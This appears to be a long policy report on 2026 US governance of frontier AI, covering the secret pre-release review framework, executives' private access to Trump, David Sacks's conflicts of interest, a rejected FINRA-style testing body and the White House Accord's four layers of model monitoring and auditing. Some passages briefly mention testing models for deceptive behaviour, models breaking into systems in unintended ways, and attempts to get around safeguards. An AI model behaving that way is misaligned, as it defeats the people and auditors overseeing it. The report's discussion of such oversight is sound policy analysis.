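The order's disclaimer of licensing power applies only to what that section authorizes, and another section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used its export powers to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House had meanwhile said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models because that would be government overreach, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

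Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Both happened before any framework for such reviews was finished.

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design that framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and a White House official said the work was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration did not publish it. The order classifies the tests of hacking ability but not the framework. Asked about this, the official said that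 being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what the public knows therefore comes from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they intend to release, and several offices share the reviewing. The framework states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release.

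Excluding open models is a big concession, because a developer cannot take back an open model once people have downloaded it. Neither the May draft nor the signed order mentions open models, so officials settled the point while designing the framework. The exclusion suits Meta and Nvidia more than the three companies known to have commented on the draft, all of which mainly sell closed models. Nvidia's Huang met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the last week of July, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Nvidia's staff took part in the August meetings. Nobody has reported what Huang asked for. The timing suggests that Nvidia may have influenced the decision, but the administration had already promoted open models in its 2025 AI Action Plan and may have needed no persuading.

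A rule with the same content would have been hard to keep secret, since the government generally cannot bind people to a rule it has not published. A voluntary framework can stay secret because it formally binds nobody. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Anyone could request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act from Treasury or the other departments that designed the framework, though they would probably withhold parts of it.

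Companies may also feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. According to Mondaq's June analysis, a developer that stayed out could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. The restrictions on Anthropic later that month showed what the government could do to a company it was worried about. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with allied governments. One of Axios' industry sources had raised the question about allies in May, before Trump signed anything.

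## Personal access to the president

Someone has personal access to the president if they can reach him without his staff screening the message. In May 2026, Sacks phoned Trump and helped stop the signing of the AI order. Trump also sometimes phones chief executives to ask what they think, which lets them make their case without requesting a meeting.

Any company can hire lobbyists, but they mostly reach staff. Registered lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count, although some of that money paid for work on other subjects. Their lobbyists occasionally meet the president. Bruce Mehlman, whose clients include IBM and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, joined technology executives at a meeting with Trump and Lutnick on 10 December 2025. But the meeting was televised, so it was a poor place for a confidential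 request, and Mehlman's firm has to file quarterly reports on its clients.

A chief executive who is friendly with the president has neither the legal authority nor the duties of a government official. The Secretary of Commerce, for example, can restrict exports of a model, but has to obey conflict-of-interest law, and Congress can call the Secretary to testify.

### Calls, dinners and gifts

The phone calls are sometimes casual. In mid-September 2026, Trump called in to a live recording of *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Huang, who was on stage, answered and put the president on speakerphone, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Hours earlier, Trump had said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president".

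Dinners offer guests a similar chance. At a White House dinner for technology leaders in September 2025, Zuckerberg and Apple's Tim Cook promoted their companies' US spending, and Trump told the guests that his administration was making it easy for them to get electricity and permits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Basks in Tech Leaders' Spending Vows at White House Dinner* (2025). A year later, during a state dinner, Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the White House Accord, according to a source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). The companies signed it the following week.

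Donors also get invitations. Federal Election Commission records show that Meta, Google, Nvidia and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inaugural committee. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump, more than a quarter of what all the registered firms earned from AI issues in nine months. Huang has given money for Trump's new White House ballroom, and Meta and other technology companies have made similar pledges, according to Hindustan Times.

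Inaugural committees and super PACs can take unlimited donations but must disclose donors' names and the amounts they gave. Donations for the White House ballroom go through a private nonprofit, which doesn't have to disclose either. The White House has released a list of ballroom donors without the amounts.

Giving money in the hope of a meeting is generally legal. To prove bribery, prosecutors must show that an official took something of value in return for an official act. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court unanimously held that setting up a meeting is not by itself an official act. It threw out the conviction of Bob McDonnell, who as governor of Virginia had accepted more than $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman and arranged meetings for him.

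It is much harder to show that gifts change policy. Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far* lists a trade investigation of Brazil, for which Trump cited its treatment of American social media companies, and a plan to consider sanctions on the officials behind the European Union's rules for online platforms. Both would help Meta. But Trump had his own quarrels with Brazil and with European speech rules, so Meta might have received the same help without giving anything.

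### David Sacks as official, adviser and investor

A government job can also give someone access that lasts after the job ends. Sacks is the hardest case to classify because he has been an official, an outside adviser and an investor, often in more than one of these roles at once.

David Sacks hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in 2024. When Trump's team offered him a job after the election, he agreed on condition that he could keep working at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). The White House made him a special government employee. Such employees may work no more than 130 days in any 12 months, and the limit counts days worked, not the length of the appointment, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*.

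Sacks planned to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley, according to a May 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Half of a working year is about 130 days, which would leave no margin under the 130-day limit for special government employees. In September 2025, Warren's office (2025) asked how many days he had worked. He held the post until March 2026, when he said he had reached the end of his time.

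The main federal conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of the criminal code, applies to special government employees. It forbids an executive branch employee to take a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that would affect the finances of the employee or of certain others, including a spouse, a business partner or an outside employer. A particular matter can be a single contract or a policy aimed at one industry, but not a policy that affects the whole economy. Willful violations carry up to five years in prison. The president and vice president are exempt.

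After an employee discloses the interest, the official who appointed them can waive the ban in advance by finding the interest too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. Sacks received two waivers in March 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to Warren's letter, the White House acknowledged in the cryptocurrency waiver that his work could affect the value of his investments, but reasoned that his remaining crypto holdings were under 3.8 percent of his total investment assets. The White House had to consult the Office of Government Ethics, but it made the decision itself.

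Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to him personally. Axios (2025) reported that a White House memo, which the administration posted online only in June 2025, covered sales of stakes in large AI and cloud companies, including Meta and xAI. The White House said he had sold or begun to sell over 99 percent of the holdings that might raise a conflict of interest.

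The Times found that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had labeled only 11 of those 449 as AI interests and classed the rest as software or hardware companies, although 41 had "AI" in their names. The dispute was partly about labels, since many software companies now market themselves as AI companies. But the White House also wrote that many of the software firms would probably use AI in their core business eventually. Sacks's public filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates of his sales, so outsiders cannot tell whether he made or lost money by serving in government.

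A later merger can also undo the effect of selling shares. Craft still holds shares in SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times, and Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in early 2026. A firm that sold its xAI shares but kept its SpaceX shares therefore owns part of a frontier developer again.

Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's ethics waivers a "sham" and compared them to an advance pardon, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks answered on his podcast that he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve." He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. His spokeswoman told the Times that the office had decided which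 kinds of AI company he should sell. In a public post quoted by TheWrap, Sacks complained that the reporters had moved to a new allegation each time he disproved one.

Sacks's work helped companies that wanted access to the president. According to the Times, he and Huang argued for selling Nvidia's chips to China at an Oval Office meeting in July 2025, and Trump approved the sales before the meeting ended. Nvidia said its main contact on foreign chip sales was Lutnick, not Sacks. Sacks's spokeswoman said that he formed his views by talking to many people and that none of his holdings gained from a separate chip deal he negotiated with the United Arab Emirates.

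Sacks's opinions would explain most of his conduct even if he had no investments. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes him as believing that any federal regulation would hurt American innovation and help China. Some administration officials were suspicious enough to privately research whether his businesses could profit from blocking regulation, but no one has reported what they found. Investors usually buy into things they already believe in, so his convictions and financial interests favor the same policies, and outsiders can't separate the two by looking at what he supports.

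### What the advisory council has to disclose

When Sacks left his White House post, he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named the council's first members on 25 March, a day before Sacks announced his move.

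The council is a federal advisory committee, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to it. Congress passed the act because it worried that private interests were using such committees to influence the government without public scrutiny. A committee must have a written charter and a fairly balanced membership. It must announce its meetings in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead, let the public attend, keep minutes and make its papers available. It can close a meeting to discuss matters such as classified material or trade secrets, and its subcommittees can often prepare advice in private.

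These duties apply only when the committee gives advice as a group, not when a member phones the president alone or when the president asks a dozen chief executives for their individual opinions at a dinner. Sacks made his call in May 2026, two months after he joined the council, and the act did not require anyone to record it. Staff had briefed him that week, so he knew the draft as a staff member would, although he did not hold a staff job.

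It is unclear how section 208 applied to him by then. The section covers advisory committee members who serve as special government employees, but not those who represent an outside interest. Covered members can receive a waiver if the government's need for their expertise outweighs the potential conflict of interest.

His influence has been easy to underestimate. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him as stepping back from day-to-day work while power passed to a wider group of officials, including Lutnick. But in September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still called him a top Trump adviser on AI. He told the network that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

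### The standards body that Trump turned down

In July 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new organization to test the most advanced AI models before release. He gave up that job by early August, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and is now chief scientist of Alphabet.

His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms fund it and have seats on its board, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The new body would test models for deceptive behavior and for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. AI companies would fund it, but independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.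 Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt unless their models reached the frontier. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* says he also wanted developers to vet key staff and publish technical details of their models.

Sacks proposed a rival plan for a looser, voluntary group modeled on the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, which runs the American film rating system. Musk supported this version, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which summarizes a Politico report. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that neither plan would have put the government in charge.

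| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Sacks's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it oversees | Brokers' conduct | Frontier models before release | AI developers, details unpublished |
| Government supervision | Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes, agency to be settled | None reported |
| Can a company refuse? | No | Yes at first, later no | Yes |

The comparison with FINRA makes the proposal look a little stronger than it is. FINRA mostly polices how brokers treat customers and has little to do with approving new investments, so it offers no real precedent for testing a product before sale. Its powers also come from securities law passed by Congress. The White House could have helped set up a voluntary body without Congress, but Hassabis's second stage, which would require a model to pass testing before release in the United States, would almost certainly have needed a statute.

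The plan had wide support at first. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI backed it, and Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall". Bessent was considering a body of this kind that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Amodei also supported testing, but wanted a federal agency to do it. TechCentral links the industry's enthusiasm to the sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June. A company that fears an overnight order from Commerce might well prefer a predictable 30-day review.

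In mid-August, officials presented a version of the plan to Trump and, separately, to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump then spoke with Zuckerberg by phone in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. A second person said that Trump had placed the call and that Zuckerberg had not asked him to change his position. According to this person, Zuckerberg had urged him to choose people for the new body who shared his own light-touch approach. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* reports both accounts, which are compatible. Influence over the appointments might have helped Meta nearly as much as stopping the plan, since a board that disliked regulation would probably have approved most models.

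Huang and Musk also raised objections with Trump, in separate conversations. According to Hindustan Times, the three men worried about who would run the body and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They preferred the existing approach. Zuckerberg also opposed any delay to releases.

The fear of concentration was reasonable, because the three companies would have known more about frontier testing than anyone else and their staff might have written many of the tests. Hassabis had tried to address this by proposing an independent majority on the board and seats for open-source representatives. But his rules would also have covered open models, and Meta and Nvidia opposed broad limits on those models. The objectors, like the supporters, had a commercial interest in the result.

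Mint described the plan as still under review in early September. By mid-September, Trump had declined to set up the group, which frustrated some of his staff. Several people told the Journal that the three executives had stalled the plan. Their account is plausible, because senior aides favored the plan and it had reached the president before the calls. But Trump had rejected AI regulation many times before and might have turned this down without hearing from anyone in the industry.

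The episode is also evidence against the simple theory that gifts secure favorable decisions. OpenAI's side lost despite the Brockmans' gift and Altman's repeated attendance at fundraisers with Trump. Money may help a company get a hearing, but Trump heard from donors on both sides.

Scripps News reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept discussing their own standards body, with or without the administration. Two weeks after the Journal's report, Trump met the chief executives for lunch at the White House, and they left with a different arrangement, which Zuckerberg had helped shape.

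### The route through senior aides

Hassabis had taken a more conventional approach, spending months briefing officials, the heads of other laboratories and European governments before he published his idea. He then presented it to White House staff over the summer. Altman and executives at Anthropic also had regular calls with White House officials about the risks of new models.

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross were the officials most open to this. In the months after the May cancellation, they and others met almost daily to discuss AI risks, and often pushed for more scrutiny. Later meetings covered biological weapons and sometimes included senior health officials. Some aides had to learn about the technology as they went, partly by asking people in the industry how it worked. This probably gave the companies a less visible kind of influence, because the people who explain a risk to an official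 also affect how serious it seems.

Working through aides has produced results, including the revived order in June. But aides can only recommend, and a chief executive who dislikes the recommendation can call the president. Some officials have complained to the companies that the White House struggles to build consensus when the industry is divided and chief executives go straight to Trump. Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, relaying Politico, also concludes that any plan officials write remains vulnerable to private objections.

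Much of what the public knows about these calls comes from anonymous officials who lost the argument and had reason to blame a billionaire's phone call rather than admit that the president disagreed with them. Executives also complain about policies that start and stop. Vice President Vance was suspicious of the companies asking for rules, and compared their requests to "a bit of a Trojan horse".

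### What a White House meeting is worth

*All the President's Friends*, a paper by Brown and Huang, two finance professors at the University of Illinois, tries to measure the value of access. They matched the names of senior executives at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms, against the visitor logs that the Obama administration published. They found 2,401 meetings with federal officials at the White House from 2009 through 2015. In a given year, about 11 percent of the companies had an executive who visited. These companies were mostly big and accounted for about 40 percent of the total market value.

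Companies were more likely to get access if they had given more to Obama's campaigns, spent more on lobbying, held more government contracts or had a larger share of their market.

Brown and Huang then estimated how much each company's share price would ordinarily have moved and subtracted that from the actual movement, a method called an event study. From one day before a meeting to ten days after it, shares rose about 0.38 percent more than expected. For a company worth $50 billion, that is $190 million. The gain was 0.51 percent for companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27 percent for the others. Brown and Huang attribute the overall gain mainly to the first group, though the others gained more than half as much.

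Share prices also rose when the White House released the logs, especially when the press had not covered the visits. This suggests that investors thought the meetings themselves were valuable, because they learned little else from the release.

Brown and Huang also used Trump's unexpected victory in 2016 as a test, because companies with access to Obama's White House were about to lose it. Over the next three days, these companies' shares did about 0.70 percent worse than those of similar companies, after allowing for campaign gifts, lobbying and government contracts. Brown and Huang also tracked companies before and after their White House meetings. Compared with similar companies that had no meetings, these companies won more government contracts afterward, and there was some evidence that they received more favorable regulatory decisions.

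The study is good evidence that access is correlated with benefits, but weaker evidence that access causes them. An executive may get a meeting because a contract is already close, or because officials want to talk to a company that is doing well, and the shares might have risen anyway. The election test avoids part of this problem, but investors may have expected Trump's policies to hurt the companies that were close to Obama regardless of their access. The logs don't record what anyone asked for, and a rise in a company's share price does not show whether the public gained or lost.

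The study would be hard to repeat for frontier AI without visitor logs from Trump's White House. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares when the calls took place in May and August 2026. A rise in Meta's or Alphabet's share price would be difficult to trace to one conversation about AI, because both companies make most of their money from advertising.

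## Voluntary commitments made at the White House

Two weeks after the press reported that Trump had turned down an AI standards body modeled on FINRA, six companies signed a one-page promise at the White House instead. A president can get a promise like this in days, without a statute. Companies can help write the terms and don't face the penalties that come with breaking a rule.

### How companies make a commitment

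No law sets a procedure for voluntary commitments. White House staff choose whom to invite, and nobody else has a right to attend or to see a draft. Either officials or one of the companies writes the text. Executives then sign it or let the White House announce that they agree. The White House normally publishes the result, because an unpublished promise puts little pressure on the companies.

A voluntary commitment is generally not a contract, because the government gives nothing definite in return and neither side intends to be legally bound. If a company breaks its commitment, officials can criticize it, leave it out of the next meeting, or look for grounds to use their powers under other laws, such as those on exports and government purchasing.

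### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to have both employees and outsiders test their models for dangers, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

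The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any on the market, so a company behind the frontier could release several models before the commitments applied to it. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The signers said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations exist, so on paper the promises still stand, and Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not cancel them. Shortly before Trump returned to office, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep their commitments, for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Silence is hard to interpret because a company can drop such a promise without announcing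 it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure how well the companies had kept their commitments. They took 30 phrases from the text, such as "insider threat detection program", and gave each company one point for every phrase that its own published documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and phrase. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

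The average score was 53 percent. The table gives some of the results, next to whether the company signed the 2026 Accord.

| Company | Joined the 2023 commitments | Score | Signed the 2026 Accord? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | No |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | No |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | Yes |
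| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | Yes |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | No |

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results, but the individual scores it describes are consistent only with the lower one. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34 percent). Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, test their models.

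These scores measure what companies disclosed, not whether they kept their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and that disclosing too much about security can weaken it. Other scores were generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for marking AI-made content, and Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

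The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The six top scorers averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other companies. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association that four of them founded the month they made the commitments. These companies may have signed because they were already doing most of what the White House asked.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments more than the companies. The text was often vague, the same commitments applied to companies in very different businesses, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. They recommend that signers of future commitments publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they have done about each one.

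### The framework that only some companies saw

In Executive Order 14409, Trump ordered a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The White House kept the framework's text private, which made checking even harder. According to Nolan, the companies invited to the briefing on 4 August 2026 agreed to the arrangement.

Even the big companies' part in writing the framework is unclear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reportedly commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that, on the morning of the briefing, people familiar with the plans said those three and Meta had yet to see details of the framework. The three may have commented on an early version and not seen the final one.

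Smaller developers complained that they could not judge whether to take part in a review whose terms they had not read, as Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. They also feared that customers would come to prefer models the government had reviewed. Developers of open models worried about this most, because the framework appears to exclude their models, and some did not know whether they could submit one voluntarily. Others in the industry thought the exclusion would help companies trying to catch up, since those companies would face fewer hurdles.

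The complaint about customers is plausible, though it depends on buyers knowing and caring which models the government has reviewed. The complaint about secrecy is stronger because the framework reportedly leaves its main criteria undefined, so a small company with a strong closed model can't tell whether officials expect to see it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has handled this problem in export controls for decades by publishing the threshold, such as a processor's speed, and keeping its assessment methods classified.

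In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories' position while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains.

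The advocacy group Protect Democracy sought records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's view that the review process has no legal basis. On 30 October, the government responded that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

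According to the list of withheld records, the framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information, although a White House official had referred to it in August as unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but only under tight conditions, so a judge may want to know when they classified this one. The record that the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump canceled the first signing.

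The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the "trusted partners" cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government said it took these names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Officials were therefore already clearing some companies' early customers five weeks before they finished the framework, a more active role than "voluntary review" suggests. No court appears to have ruled on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

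### The Accord of September 2026

Trump invited 31 guests to lunch on 29 September, and six of the companies represented signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two executives from the data company Palantir attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all joined the 2023 commitments.

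*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at the previous week's state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. The only unusual thing about a company chief writing the first version of a government document on his own industry was how openly people talked about it. The public doesn't know what the other companies or White House staff changed.

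Each signer committed to four layers of control. First, the company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. This monitoring covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the company addresses their findings. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes long extracts from the accord.

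Banks and listed companies have long had outside audits. The National Law Review calls the outside audit the Accord's most interesting feature, but notes that the signers did not settle who counts as independent, what an auditor must test, or what a board must do after a bad report. No agency supervises the signers, and they do not have to publish the audits.

Musk said the executives had agreed to something like "grading each other's homework", according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). But under the published text, each company picks and pays its own auditor, and rivals do not inspect one another.

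Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", though it has no legal weight. The signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to AP, Trump also said the executives had agreed to calm opposition to data centers by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs. That agreement isn't among the four commitments, so his statement is the only public evidence of it.

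The text fairly clearly favors Zuckerberg's position over Amodei's. It opens by stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which Zuckerberg had argued all month, and its four layers do not address the slower pace of development that Amodei had called for. The companies that wanted more oversight did get outside evaluators. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump's officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do this work because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slowing AI down. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluation, so this part of the Accord required little new from them.

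### The task force and the deadlines

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, presenting it as a follow-up to the Accord. Its report would be due on 12 February 2027, 120 days after it adopted its charter. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the members are to examine risks to sectors such as finance, energy and water, and Sacks is listed as an outside participant. Under the reported charter, they are also to consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, which could lead to a new law.

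Trump said the Force would also talk to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Unlike an agency writing a rule, the Force has no duty to publish what they tell it or to reply. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

On 3 December, members of the Force met the six signers and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement.

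| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord much easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since each company is due to have an auditor by New Year's Day. The order is a little odd, though, because companies will hire auditors a month before they need any standards to audit against, and a board committee could review compliance with standards that the company adopted the same day. The first reviews will probably cover whether the auditors, standards and committees are in place, and it will take longer to learn whether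 they catch any problems.

### The Accord compared with a rule

Suppose an agency had issued the same four layers as a rule.

| | The Accord | A rule with the same content |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Reportedly Zuckerberg, with changes the public can't trace | Agency staff, who must answer significant comments |
| Who has to comply | Six signers | Every company that fits the rule's definition |
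| Proof of compliance | The company's auditor reports to the company's board | Records or reports that the agency can demand |
| Penalty | None | Whatever the statute provides, often fines |
| How it ends | A company stops complying | A new rulemaking, a court ruling or an act of Congress |
| Companies not invited | No say in the text, and no duties | Can comment and sue, but have to comply |

Authorship matters here because the White House process didn't require anyone to answer objections. Zuckerberg could have sent an agency the same page in a rulemaking, and the agency could have adopted much of it. But a university or a rival could have objected that an auditor the company hires and pays isn't independent, and the agency would have had to answer or risk losing in court.

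Microsoft and Amazon were left out, so they have no new duties, whereas a rule would have imposed some on them. But Arnold & Porter thinks courts and customers might start to treat the four layers as the normal standard of care. Every developer would then have to meet terms that six companies agreed on.

The Accord took about a week from the state dinner to the signing, and its first deadlines arrive three months later. A rule would probably have taken years, if an agency could have found a statute to support it. So unless Congress acted, the realistic alternative in September 2026 was probably no federal requirement.

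### Could consumer-protection law enforce the promises?

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. A company breaks the law if it makes a claim, even a voluntary one, that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. In 2011, for example, the FTC accused Google of breaking its privacy promises when it launched a social network called Buzz, and of falsely claiming to follow a voluntary program for handling European data. Google settled and agreed to twenty years of privacy audits.

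The FTC could bring a similar case over the Accord if a company told customers that an outside auditor was checking its models when none was. Zuckerberg made such a case easier by saying the Accord was meant to assure customers that the technology works as intended, which suggests the promises are supposed to affect what people buy.

But most of the text would be hard to enforce. A court might well find words like "robust" too vague to mislead anyone, and a company that agreed only to "aim" for a January board meeting can miss it without having said anything false. The specific promises from December are a better basis for a case, but they come from a White House statement, so the FTC would probably have to show that a company had repeated them itself. Because specific promises are easier to enforce, lawyers have a reason to advise companies to promise as little detail as possible.

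Deception law also applies only to companies that pretend to keep a promise. A company that announces it is leaving the Accord no longer misleads anyone, and could then drop its auditor without penalty. For a first offense, the FTC can usually get only an order to stop, and the company faces fines if it later violates that order. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for violating the Buzz settlement.

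The FTC might not want to bring a case, because its chairman, Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is working with the signers to carry out the Accord. State attorneys general enforce similar laws and don't answer to the president, so they are more likely to act. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that state attorneys general, the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and private plaintiffs are all becoming more aggressive over AI.

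### The antitrust problem

Competitors that make a promise together also risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the federal government, the states and injured customers can sue.

In his essay of 12 September 2026 calling for slower development, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

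The subscribers claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok worse value. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's ideas on the day he published them. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, only to "collective restraint".

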